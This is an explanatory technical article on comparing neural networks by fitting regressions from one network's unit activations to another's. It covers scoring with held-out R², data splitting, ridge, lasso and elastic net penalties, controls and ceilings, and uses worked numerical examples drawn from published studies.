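# Measuring functional similarity between neural networks by regressing one network's units on another's

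## What does it mean to predict one network's units from another's?

Regressing one neural network's units on another's measures how similar the two networks are internally. A researcher shows both networks the same inputs, records each internal unit's output for each input, and fits a regression that predicts the units of one network from the units of the other. If the predictions stay accurate on inputs not used in the fitting, the two networks encode those inputs in related ways. It is harder to establish that they also work in the same way.

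### Units, layers and seeds

An artificial neural network passes its input, say the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit takes the numbers coming out of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation for that input. In many vision networks the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

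$$a = \max(0,\; w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + c)$$

A ReLU unit therefore outputs either a positive number or zero. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image to produce a map of responses called a channel. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) count each channel as one unit in *Convergent Learning*. The first layer of the networks they trained has 96 channels, each with values at 55 × 55 positions.

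Training begins with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the network makes fewer errors on its examples. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines the initial weights and usually the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed produces different weights but often much the same accuracy. Li and colleagues trained four networks from different random initial weights on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks ranked the correct label first for between 58.65% and 58.84% of the test photographs. Nobody can tell from such similar accuracies whether the networks solve the task in the same way.

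Comparing the weights directly does not help much, because a unit in one network need not correspond to the unit with the same number in the other. If you swap units 17 and 40 in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. The units in a layer of 96 can be ordered in about 10<sup>150</sup> ways, and training doesn't favor any of them. The scale of the weights is also arbitrary. With ReLU, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

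Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, count both of these symmetries among the reasons why very different weights can carry out the same function. They work mainly with linear networks, which have no ReLU, and there the freedom goes a good deal further. Suppose a first set of weights $W_1$ turns the input $x$ into the activations of a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and a second set $W_2$ turns those activations into the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

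$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\, x$$

The network on the right gives the same output as the one on the left for every input. But its hidden units are combinations of the left network's hidden units, and possibly none of them responds like any single unit on the left.

Two networks can have different weights without differing in any way that matters. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) asked whether the differences between retrained networks are "genuine or just apparent". Regression addresses this question by ignoring the weights and comparing only how the units respond.

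### The source matrix and the target matrix

A researcher feeds the same $n$ inputs to two networks and records the responses of one layer in each. The regression uses the units of one network, the source, to predict the units of the other, the target. The source responses form a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and the target responses form a matrix $Y$ with $n$ rows and $q$ columns. Each row corresponds to an input and each column to a unit. Row 5 of $X$ and row 5 of $Y$ therefore hold responses to the same input, but column 5 of $X$ has no particular relation to column 5 of $Y$. The two layers can differ in size, so $p$ and $q$ need not be equal.

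Linear regression predicts each target unit as a weighted sum of source units plus a constant. For target unit $j$ and a given input,

$$\hat{y}_j = b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{p} x_i\, w_{ij}$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of source unit $i$. In its plainest form the regression chooses the weights that make the squared differences between predicted and actual activations as small as possible. Put together, the weights for all the target units form a matrix $W$ with $p$ rows and $q$ columns, and this matrix is the mapping. It belongs to neither network. A large weight $w_{ij}$ means that source unit $i$ is useful for predicting target unit $j$, not that any connection runs between them.

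The mapping could be more flexible than this. A researcher could, for example, train a third neural network to turn $X$ into $Y$. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) explain in *Beyond linear regression*, a paper on relating models to brain data, that a powerful enough mapping can turn the features of an early layer into those of a late one, erasing the difference the researcher set out to measure. The same problem arises with two artificial networks: the more the mapping transforms the source's features, the less its success reveals about the source. They argue that the right amount of flexibility depends on the question, but see good reason to keep the mapping limited when comparing sets of features.

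### Scoring a prediction

As a toy example of how the scores work, suppose the source layer has two units, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the target is a single unit $t$. We fit the regression on images 1 to 4 and hold out images 5 to 7.

| Image | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $t$ (actual) | $t$ (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fitting) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (fitting) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 (fitting) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
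| 4 (fitting) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 (held out) | 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 (held out) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 (held out) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Least squares finds the rule $\hat t = 2s_1 + s_2$, which fits the first four images perfectly. The rule is off by one on two of the three held-out images.

R², the coefficient of determination, compares these misses with the misses of a very lazy predictor that always guesses the target's mean:

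$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

The held-out values of $t$ are 6, 3 and 0, with a mean of 3. The lazy predictor's squared errors add up to 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 and the regression's to 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so R² is 1 − 2/18, or about 0.89. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0. To score a whole layer, we can add up the squared errors across all the target units before dividing. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) define the R² between two networks this way in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, as the total fraction of variance that the fit explains.

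The other common score, correlation, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predicted and actual activations rise and fall together, regardless of their scale. Here it is 0.97. Doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged but lower R² to about −2.6. Li and colleagues chose correlation for comparing single units because the scale of a unit's activations is arbitrary.

The held-out images matter because a regression with many weights can fit almost any target on the images used to fit it. The toy regression had three free parameters, two weights and a constant, so it could have matched any three target values, even random ones, if it had been fitted to only three images. With 4,096 source units, a common width in older image networks, least squares can in general reproduce any target exactly on up to 4,097 images, so an R² of 1 on those images would not be evidence that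 the networks are similar.

Testing on new inputs reveals such a fit. In one control experiment, *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019) used 2,048 features from a neural network to predict where images lie in a psychological similarity space, a map that places similar things close together. With the correct targets, linear regression reached an R² of 0.37 on images outside the fitting set. With the targets shuffled among the images, it scored −0.18, worse than guessing the mean, because the weights had captured chance patterns in the fitting images. From here on, linear predictivity always means performance on held-out inputs.

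### From brains to networks

The procedure came from visual neuroscience, where an encoding model predicts the response of a neuron or a patch of brain tissue from features of what the subject is looking at. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) took these features from an artificial network. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a high-level area for recognising objects, while the animals viewed 5,760 images of objects. For each site, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's units, which they called a "synthetic neuron", on some of the images and tested it on others. The network's top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance, which is the variance in a site's response that is not trial-to-trial noise. This was nearly double the figure for the best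 rival model, even though they had fitted only the weights in the sum to neural data.

Soon afterwards, researchers began comparing artificial networks with each other instead of with brains. Lenc and Vedaldi learned mappings between convolutional networks, and Li and colleagues fitted a regression from one network's units to another's to investigate whether separately trained networks learn the same features. Researchers still use this approach. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) builds its regression-based measure on Li and colleagues' work and on Brain-Score, a benchmark for comparing networks with brains. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also compares representations with a learned linear regression.

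Replacing the brain with a network makes several things easier. An ordinary trained network produces the same activations each time it receives a given input, so there is no noise to correct for. The researcher can record every unit instead of a few hundred sites. The researcher can also switch units off and measure the effect at almost no cost, which is difficult and expensive in an animal.

### Responding alike and doing the same job

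If the held-out R² is high, we might call the two networks functionally similar, which can mean at least two things. It can mean that the units respond alike, so that whatever drives a unit in one network also drives a unit, or some combination of units, in the other. It can also mean that the units play the same part in producing the network's output.

Papers use "functional similarity" in different ways. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, reserve the term for similarity of outputs and classify regression as a measure of "representational similarity". Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two layers functionally similar if they support the same downstream behaviour. Neither definition is quite the same as units playing the same part. Two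 networks can agree on every output while their hidden layers differ, as with the blended network above, and a layer can hold information that would support some behaviour even if the network never uses it.

In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle use lowercase "representation" for any encoding of the input, whether or not the system uses it, and "Representation" with a capital R for information that the system uses to produce its behaviour. In their example, an experimenter can work out from the activity of face-selective neurons that a person is looking at a house or a chair, but if the brain does not use that activity to recognise houses and chairs, it is only an encoding of them. They argue that telling the two apart requires interfering with the system, for instance by silencing units and seeing what fails.

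Regression directly measures what a layer encodes, but it does not measure how later layers use that information, because $X$ and $Y$ contain only the activations of one layer from each network. Suppose two networks each have a unit that responds to wheels. In the first, later layers use that unit to recognise cars. In the second, they recognise cars by their windows and give the wheel unit a weight of zero. The regression would predict one wheel unit from the other just as well as it would if both networks relied on wheels. But people who ask whether two networks work the same way usually want to know what role units like these play.

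A high score may still be good evidence about how features are used, since networks trained on the same task might well use similar features in similar ways. The strength of that evidence depends partly on which mappings the regression allows. Suppose the target layer is a copy of the source layer with its units reordered. Each target unit can then be predicted from exactly one source unit, and $W$ is all zeros except for a single 1 in every row and column. If the target layer is instead a thorough blend of the source layer, like the one $Q$ produced, predicting each target unit requires most of the source units, and there may be no single source unit that comes close to matching it. Given enough data, a regression that can use every source unit reaches an R² of 1 in both cases, so its score doesn't distinguish them. A regression limited to a few source units per target unit will do well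 on the reordered copy and badly on the blend.

Researchers who want to know whether two networks work alike can predict each unit in one network from many units in the other, or from only a few. Ridge regression spreads its weights over many source units, while lasso regression pushes most of the weights to zero. In a purely linear network the choice would hardly matter, because the next layer can undo any blend of units. Prince and colleagues argue that it matters in ReLU networks, where only positive signals travel onward, so each unit's response pattern helps determine what later layers receive. Others may reply that a mapping from few units will miss information that the two networks share but spread over their units differently.

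## How is a cross-model regression fitted and scored?

Once $X$ and $Y$ exist, fitting the regression takes about one line of code, and most of the decisions that affect the score come before or after it. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) used artificial networks on both sides of the regression, with a network of known architecture in place of brain recordings, to test whether the regressions that neuroscientists use can identify the right model of a brain. Other researchers make different choices at nearly every step of the procedure.

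### Choosing inputs and layers

Han and colleagues tried four sets of images: 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects, 3,000 ImageNet photographs, 3,000 images from the web, and 135 textures and noise patterns. For each set they measured how far a source with the target's own architecture outscored sources with other architectures. The textures and noise separated the architectures worst, even in early layers, but that set was less than a twentieth the size of any other, which may explain part of the result. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, yet the web images separated the architectures at least as well as the ImageNet photographs, so the inputs need not come from the training data.

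If the two networks share an architecture, it is natural to compare each layer with its counterpart. Layers in different architectures have no agreed counterparts, so Han and colleagues fitted a regression from every source layer and kept the best score for each target layer. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this kind of search inflates scores, because the best of many chance results is higher than a typical one. Deeper networks offer more chances, since two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 24-layer networks have 576. One remedy is to choose the source layer using one set of inputs and report its score on another.

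The score also depends on whether the researcher records units before or after their nonlinear function. Li and colleagues recorded activations after the ReLU. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) tried both in networks that used softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, and differed only in their random seed. Before the softplus, the responses of two networks were close to linearly related at every layer. After it, linear regression predicted the intermediate layers only moderately well, but the sums going into the next layer were again close to linearly related. A moderate score for an intermediate layer may therefore reflect the nonlinear function more than what the two networks learned.

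### Convolutional and other large layers

The first layer in Li and colleagues' networks produces 96 × 55 × 55 = 290,400 numbers for each image. If we counted each one as a unit, the mapping between two such layers would need about 84 billion weights.

The simplest way to shrink the problem is to average each channel over all its positions, which leaves 96 numbers per image. The average loses all information about location, so a channel that detects vertical edges gives the same value whether a fence is on the left or the right of the image.

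Li and colleagues instead used a 1×1 convolution, which applies one 96 × 96 matrix of weights at every position. This is equivalent to giving each position its own row in $X$ and $Y$, so one image supplies 3,025 rows. Those rows carry much less information than 3,025 separate images would, because the values at neighbouring positions are computed from overlapping patches of the same image. The method also assumes that a feature appears at the same place in both networks' maps.

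Thobani and colleagues kept only the central units, which respond to the middle of the image. Each image then supplies one row of data, and the regression compares units that respond to the same part of the image. However, this leaves most of the layer unused.

Han and colleagues kept all the positions and shrank the source layer with a sparse random projection, which multiplies the activations by a random matrix consisting mostly of zeros. Each new feature is a random mixture of old ones. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a number of mixtures that is enough to preserve the distances between images to within a chosen tolerance. That number depends on how many images there are, not on how many units. For 3,000 images and a tolerance of 10%, it is 6,862. The drawback is that each weight in the mapping now belongs to a mixture of units, so the weights don't show which source units predict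 a given target unit.

Many researchers also normalise the activations before fitting. Li and colleagues shifted every channel to a mean of zero and scaled all the channels in a layer to the same standard deviation. Without this step, channels with large activations dominate the squared error, and the fit predicts them well at the expense of channels with small ones. Normalising also gives a penalty of a given strength roughly the same effect in different layers. But it builds in a judgement about similarity, because a target channel that barely varies now counts as much as one that varies a lot.

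### Splitting the data and choosing the penalty

Ridge and lasso regression both add a penalty for large weights to the squared error, and the researcher has to decide how strong to make it. The held-out inputs can't help with this decision, because they would then have influenced the fit they are supposed to test. Han and colleagues solved the problem with nested cross-validation. With 3,000 images, it works like this:

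1. Set aside 600 images for testing, which leaves 2,400.
2. Divide the 2,400 into four groups of 600. Fit the regression on three groups and test it on the fourth, once for each candidate penalty (they tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100), and rotate until each group has served as the test.
3. Refit on all 2,400 images with the penalty that did best.
4. Score this regression on the 600 images from step 1.
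5. Repeat the whole process four more times with a different 600 set aside, so that every image serves once as a test image.

A penalty that suits one pair of networks can work badly for another. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, fitted mappings between the final outputs of networks that had processed the same photographs of faces. They scored each mapping by how often a mapped face landed closest to another photograph of the same person. Their ridge regressions all used a penalty of 0.1. On one set of photographs, mapping from SAM, a network built to outline objects, to the vision-language model InternVL3 identified the right person 17.7% of the time with ridge regression and 63.6% with no penalty. Ridge regression approaches ordinary least squares as its penalty approaches zero, so a small enough penalty would have closed most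 of that gap.

Rubab and colleagues put all the photographs of any one person on the same side of the split between fitting and test data, since otherwise a mapping could do well on the test photographs by having fitted other pictures of the same people. They also centred the test data with means from the fitting data, so that the mapping used no information from the test faces. Similarly, anyone who treats positions in a convolutional layer as separate rows should keep all the positions from one image on the same side of the split.

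### Why the number of inputs matters

As with the 4,096-unit layer earlier, an unpenalised regression can fit any target exactly once the source has at least as many independent units as there are inputs. With fewer units the problem shrinks but doesn't vanish. If the target has nothing to do with the source, least squares with $p$ source units still achieves, on the inputs used for fitting, an expected score of

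$$E[R^2] = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

With 500 source units and 1,001 inputs, that is an R² of 0.5 from chance alone.

Kornblith and colleagues turned this into a general objection. Many similarity measures stay the same when a layer's activation matrix $X$ is replaced with $XA$, for any invertible matrix $A$. This invariance is appealing because the next layer's weights could undo $A$, but they proved that any measure with it cannot distinguish between layers at least as wide as the number of inputs, $n$. Suppose two layers have equal width $p \ge n$ and activation matrices $X_1$ and $X_2$, both of rank $n$. We can add $p-n$ rows to each to make square, invertible matrices $X_1'$ and $X_2'$. If $A = X_1'^{-1}X_2'$, then $X_1A = X_2$. A measure unaffected by $A$ must therefore give $X_1$ and $X_2$ the same score against any third layer, however different the two are.

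The R² of a plain linear regression has this invariance only on the source side. A wide enough source gets a perfect score for any target.

Their second objection is about scale, and it applies even when there are many inputs. They observed that networks trained from different seeds resemble each other most in the directions along which their activations vary most. Least squares ignores how much the source varies in each direction. If we shrink one source signal to a thousandth of its size, its weight grows a thousandfold and the predictions stay the same. A source in which the target's main signal is faint will therefore score as well as one in which that signal dominates.

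Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image network from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the corresponding one. It was 45.4% of the time when they measured similarity with linear regression, and 99.3% of the time with linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which fits no mapping and instead compares which pairs of inputs produce similar activations in each layer. However, they fitted the regression without a penalty and scored it on the same images they had fitted it to. In translation networks, with 75,804 word tokens as inputs, the gap varied widely with where in the layer they recorded the activations. Regression scored 78.1% against 78.6% for linear CKA in one case, and 36.9% against 73.6% in another.

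Held-out testing addresses the first objection but not the second, because a weak but noiseless signal predicts responses to new inputs just as well as a strong one.

A ridge penalty reduces overfitting and, by discouraging large weights, makes the fit rely less on faint signals in the source. Han and colleagues had 6,862 source features and only 2,400 images in each fit, so without a penalty their regressions could have matched any target exactly. Rubab and colleagues found that unpenalised regression overfitted when they had few faces to fit on, while ridge regression still identified more than 70% of people correctly with a tenth of the data. With enough data, unpenalised regression did better.

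Kornblith and colleagues accept that a well-chosen penalty improves predictions on new inputs, but object that it makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. I think this is a fair criticism of any single reported score. The best penalty depends on the number of inputs, so the same two networks can score differently with 1,000 images and with 10,000. A researcher can at least check this by repeating the analysis with more inputs and seeing whether the score keeps rising.

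### Combining the units, and predicting in reverse

The regression gives a separate score for each target unit, and a layer can have thousands of units. Han and colleagues took the median correlation over 3,000 target units, and Thobani and colleagues took the median R². Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) took the mean correlation in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*.

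Both the choice and the direction of prediction can matter a lot. Suppose the source layer has three units carrying independent signals $a$, $b$ and $c$, all with the same variance, and the target layer has two units carrying only $a$ and $b$. Predicting the target from the source gives both target units an R² of 1. In the other direction, $a$ and $b$ again score 1, but the target units contain no information about $c$, so the best available guess for $c$ is its mean, which scores 0. The average R² across the three units is then 2/3.

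| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-signal layer predicts two-signal layer | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Two-signal layer predicts three-signal layer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

The median does not show the difference. The pooled R², which adds up the squared errors before dividing, also gives 2/3 here, but it would give 1/3 if $c$ had four times the variance of the other signals. Thobani and colleagues average the two directions, which would give 5/6 in this example (using means). This average is a reasonable summary of how much the layers share, but it doesn't show which one has the extra signal.

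Real networks also show this asymmetry. Rubab and colleagues found that the mapping's rate of identifying the right person differed between the two directions by an average of 15.7 percentage points, and by more than 49 points for some pairs. They attribute part of the difference to width, because a mapping into a narrow layer may have to discard information. Width can't be the whole explanation, since Florence-2, a fairly wide network, was also a difficult target. Their test depends on how well the target network separates people, which an R² would not measure.

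### Controls and ceilings

A held-out R² of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what other comparisons would have scored.

The least demanding control is to shuffle the inputs, pairing each target response with the wrong image, and rerun the whole analysis. Any similarity that remains comes from the size of the layers, the number of inputs or a mistake in the procedure. Gröger and colleagues repeat the shuffle many times and count how often the shuffled score matches or beats the real one. If none of 99 shuffles does, the probability of getting such a high score by chance is at most about 1/100. When the reported score is the best over many pairs of layers, they repeat the entire search for each shuffle, so that each shuffled score is also the best over those pairs.

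This correction was developed for measures that don't use held-out inputs, where chance scores rise with the width of the layer. After the correction, much of the reported tendency for larger networks to become more alike disappeared, at least for measures that compare the overall structure of two layers. With held-out R², shuffled data should score around zero or below, and a clearly positive score on shuffled data suggests that information has leaked between the fitting and test sets. Wu and colleagues had the width problem with brain scans of people viewing 1,000 images, and dropped two measures from that analysis because the scans had so many more measurement points than images that the scores were inflated.

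A regression can easily beat a shuffled-input baseline, because any two networks that process the same image will have something in common. An untrained network with the same architecture is a harder test. Its random weights still preserve a good deal of information about edges and brightness, which a regression can use. If the untrained network predicts the target as well as the trained one does, training does not explain the score.

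This does happen, at least in comparisons with brains. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) compared networks with the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what we see. Untrained networks had a correlation of about 0.1 with it, which fell to 0.011 after one pass through the training data with backpropagation, the standard training method. Another training rule left the correlation at 0.044, which someone might have credited to training without the untrained control. When Kornblith and colleagues compared artificial networks using CKA, they found the opposite pattern, with trained networks much more similar to each other than to untrained ones.

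Comparing a layer with one that should not match it tests whether the score is specific to that layer. If the source's layer 2 predicts the target's layer 7 as well as the source's layer 7 does, the regression is probably picking up information present throughout the network. Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to whole networks. They compared scores for pairs of vision models from the same family, which share an architecture and a training method, with scores for pairs from different families.

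Researchers usually set the ceiling for R² by using a second copy of the target network, trained from a different seed, to predict the target. A separately trained network is not expected to reach the R² of 1 that a network gets when predicting itself. If two copies of the same network predict each other with an R² of 0.65, then an R² of 0.6 between two different architectures is close to the best that could be expected.

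This ceiling is a reference point that scores can exceed. For several layers in three of their target networks, Han and colleagues found that a source with a different architecture had a higher median score than a retrained copy of the target. Thobani and colleagues estimated a different ceiling by training a seven-layer network on responses to a million images to do the mapping. This estimates how much of the target any function of the source could predict, which helps separate information the source lacks from information a linear mapping cannot extract.

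## How do ridge and lasso regression differ in what they assume?

Ridge and lasso regression can both in principle produce any matrix of weights, but they differ in which weights they penalize heavily. In a wide layer, many weight matrices predict the target about equally well, so the penalty largely determines which one the regression returns.

### The two penalties

Suppose we have subtracted each unit's mean from its activations, so that the regression needs no constant. For a target unit with activation $y_k$ on input $k$, ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise half the mean squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights (the L2 penalty):

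$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(y_k-\sum_{i=1}^{p} x_{ki}w_i\Big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i^2$$

Lasso regression penalises the absolute weights instead (the L1 penalty):

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(y_k-\sum_{i=1}^{p} x_{ki}w_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{p} |w_i|$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Papers and software packages scale the error and penalty terms differently, so the strength of the penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$ may differ from one to another.

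For ridge regression, setting the derivative to zero gives the weights for all the target units at once:

$$W=(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. When the source has more units than there are inputs, $X^\top X$ has no inverse and least squares has infinitely many solutions. Adding $n\lambda I$ makes the matrix invertible, so ridge regression always has exactly one solution. Lasso has no such general formula, because the absolute value has no derivative at zero. Software usually finds the lasso weights iteratively, separately for each target unit.

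That corner is also the reason lasso sets weights to exactly zero. It is easiest to see when the source units are uncorrelated and have variance 1, because each weight can then be worked out on its own. If least squares would give a unit the weight $c$, the two methods give

$$w_{\text{ridge}}=\frac{c}{1+\lambda}\qquad\qquad w_{\text{lasso}}=\operatorname{sign}(c)\,\max(|c|-\lambda,\,0)$$

Consider a weight that is already small, say 0.01. Reducing it to zero saves lasso $0.01\lambda$ but saves ridge only $0.00005\lambda$. The ridge penalty pulls on a weight with a force of $\lambda w$, which fades away as the weight shrinks, so the weight never quite reaches zero. The lasso penalty pulls with the same force $\lambda$ all the way down. If the unit improves the fit too little to resist that pull, its weight stays at zero. With $\lambda=0.1$:

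| Least squares | Ridge | Lasso | Lasso without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.727 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.273 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.30 | −0.273 | −0.20 | 0 |

Ridge shrinks every weight by the same percentage, whereas lasso shrinks every weight by the same amount. The last column follows the rule $\max(c-\lambda, 0)$, which is a ReLU, as Bowren (2021) notes in *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications*.

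We can also read the penalties as assumptions about the weights before seeing any data. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, describe ridge as assuming that the weights follow a bell curve around zero, and lasso as assuming a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and fatter tails. Ridge therefore assumes that each target unit depends a little on many source units, while lasso assumes that it depends heavily on a few.

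### Two correlated units

Units in the same layer are rarely uncorrelated, and correlation is where the two methods come apart. Suppose the source has two units, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The target unit is an exact copy of $s_1$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and plenty of inputs, the results are:

| | Weight on $s_1$ | Weight on $s_2$ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
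| Ridge | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.985 |
| Lasso | 0.9 | 0 | 0.99 |

The R² values of these mappings are too similar to favor either one. But if we use the weights to identify corresponding units, ridge gives nearly a quarter of the total weight to a unit that isn't needed to predict the target, while lasso gives all of it to the right unit.

To see where the ridge weights come from, split $s_1$ into a part that the two units share and a part that distinguishes them:

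$$s_1=\tfrac12(s_1+s_2)+\tfrac12(s_1-s_2)$$

The source has a variance of 1.9 along the shared direction and only 0.1 along the difference direction, with both directions scaled to length one. Ridge multiplies the part of the weights along a direction with variance $v$ by $v/(v+\lambda)$, which here is 0.95 for the shared part and 0.5 for the difference. The resulting weights are $0.475+0.25=0.725$ and $0.475-0.25=0.225$.

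Lasso gives $s_1$ a weight of 0.9, which leaves an error of $0.1s_1$. The covariance of this error with $s_2$ is 0.09, just under the penalty of 0.1, so lasso gives $s_2$ a weight of zero.

The example favours lasso because the target is a single source unit. The weights also depend on the size of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.01$, ridge gives weights of about 0.95 and 0.04, and as the penalty approaches zero both methods recover weights of 1 and 0. But researchers with more source units than images often need a larger penalty.

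### When several units would do

Lasso's choice of a single unit is unreliable when the data barely distinguish that unit from another. Suppose two source units have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.80 and 0.79 with the target. All three have variance 1, and $\lambda$ is again 0.1. Lasso gives the source units weights of 0.70 and 0. If the correlations with the target are instead 0.79 and 0.80 in a new sample of images, lasso gives weights of 0 and 0.70. The reported match has switched to a different unit, although the networks' responses have barely changed. Ridge's weights change much less, from 0.43 and 0.33 to 0.33 and 0.43.

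Zou and Hastie note that lasso tends to select one unit from a highly correlated group, and that the choice of unit is arbitrary. They also prove that when two source units are identical, ridge must give them equal weights, while lasso can divide the weight between them in any proportion without changing its objective, so it has no unique solution.

They proposed the elastic net as a compromise. It adds both penalties to the squared error:

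$$\lambda_1\sum_i|w_i|+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$$

The absolute-value penalty removes weak units, and the squared penalty pulls the weights of similar units together. The gap between two such weights has an upper bound proportional to $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}/\lambda_2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the units, so near-duplicates get nearly equal weights. Because both penalties shrink the weights, Zou and Hastie correct the result by multiplying it by $1+\lambda_2$. In the earlier example, setting both penalties to 0.1 gives weights of about 0.74 and 0.19 after this correction.

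The elastic net has therefore kept $s_2$, which isn't needed to predict the target. Zou and Hastie had gene studies in mind, where researchers want to find every gene in a group that works together, but someone looking for the counterpart of a single unit may not want the whole group.

If two source units respond almost identically to every image in the set, none of these penalties can determine which of them corresponds to the target. Ivanova and colleagues list correlated features among the reasons to be wary of interpreting individual weights, and add that the penalty itself influences the weights. One can check for this problem by refitting the lasso on random halves of the images and counting how often it selects each source unit. If the selection keeps switching among a small group of units, the data can at most identify that group.

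Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, trace the problem to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Different combinations of features can then produce identical predictions. To predict brain scans of people listening to stories, they first converted the network's features into a larger set of sparse, non-negative ones, each meant to stand for one concept. The new features predicted brain activity as well as the original ones, and their weights were much easier to interpret.

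### Rotating the source

A good way to find out what a method assumes is to change the source in some way and see whether the predictions change. Suppose we replace the two units in the first example with

$$u=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}\qquad\qquad v=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

This rotates the activation space by 45 degrees (with a reflection, which makes no difference here). It preserves all the information and the distance between every pair of inputs, but each new unit is a mix of the two old ones.

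Ridge regression gives $u$ and $v$ weights of 0.67 and 0.35. In terms of the original units, the prediction is still $0.725s_1+0.225s_2$. Lasso gives $u$ a weight of 0.65 and drops $v$, whose variance is too small for the improvement in fit to outweigh the penalty. Its prediction becomes about $0.46s_1+0.46s_2$, and R² falls from 0.99 to 0.94.

Ridge regression's predictions don't change when we rotate $X$, because an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation or reflection) preserves the sum of squared weights. If we replace $X$ with $XQ$, the weights $Q^\top w$ make the same predictions as $w$ did and have the same ridge penalty. The lasso penalty uses the sum of absolute weights, which can change. For example, rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum from 1 to 1.41. Lasso therefore penalizes a signal more when it is spread across units, which only makes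 sense if the individual units matter.

Rotating the units can change ridge's predictions if we then rescale every unit to the same variance. Rescaling $u$ and $v$ changes the ridge prediction to about $0.91s_1$, with no contribution from $s_2$. Many studies normalise their units before fitting, as Li and colleagues did, so their ridge scores depend somewhat on the choice of units.

According to Khosla and Williams (2023) in *Soft Matching Distance*, single units matter because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. If two units have sums of 1 and −1 before the ReLU, it turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the values become 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back returns 1 and −1. Rotating a layer before its ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, unless something else compensates. They suggest that this could lead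 training to favour some axes over others, which would make the response patterns of single units recur across networks.

The scientific reason for a sparse mapping is to find which part of one network matches which part of the other. If each unit is a working part of its network, a mapping that blends hundreds of units can hide these matches. But units may not be the right parts to compare. According to *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), two networks that represent the same features can get low scores if their units mix those features differently. This affects both measures that match single units and linear regression, because a linear mapping cannot always unmix the features of a layer that has more features than units.

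### Forbidding negative weights

Prince, Conwell and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, recommend combining lasso with a positivity constraint, which forbids negative weights. Suppose a target unit responds to faces and a source unit responds to landscapes. Photographs of landscapes rarely show a large face, so a negative weight on the landscape unit helps predict the face unit's response. But the two units respond to quite different things, and few people would call them counterparts.

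To illustrate this, they generated 100 random features and a target, each defined by its responses to two images. When they allowed negative weights, regression gave strong weights to many features pointing away from the target. With the positivity constraint, the weights concentrated on features pointing in roughly the same direction as the target, most compactly with lasso. They measured this with a score called tuning reorientation, then tested the constraint on a face-selective area of the brain.

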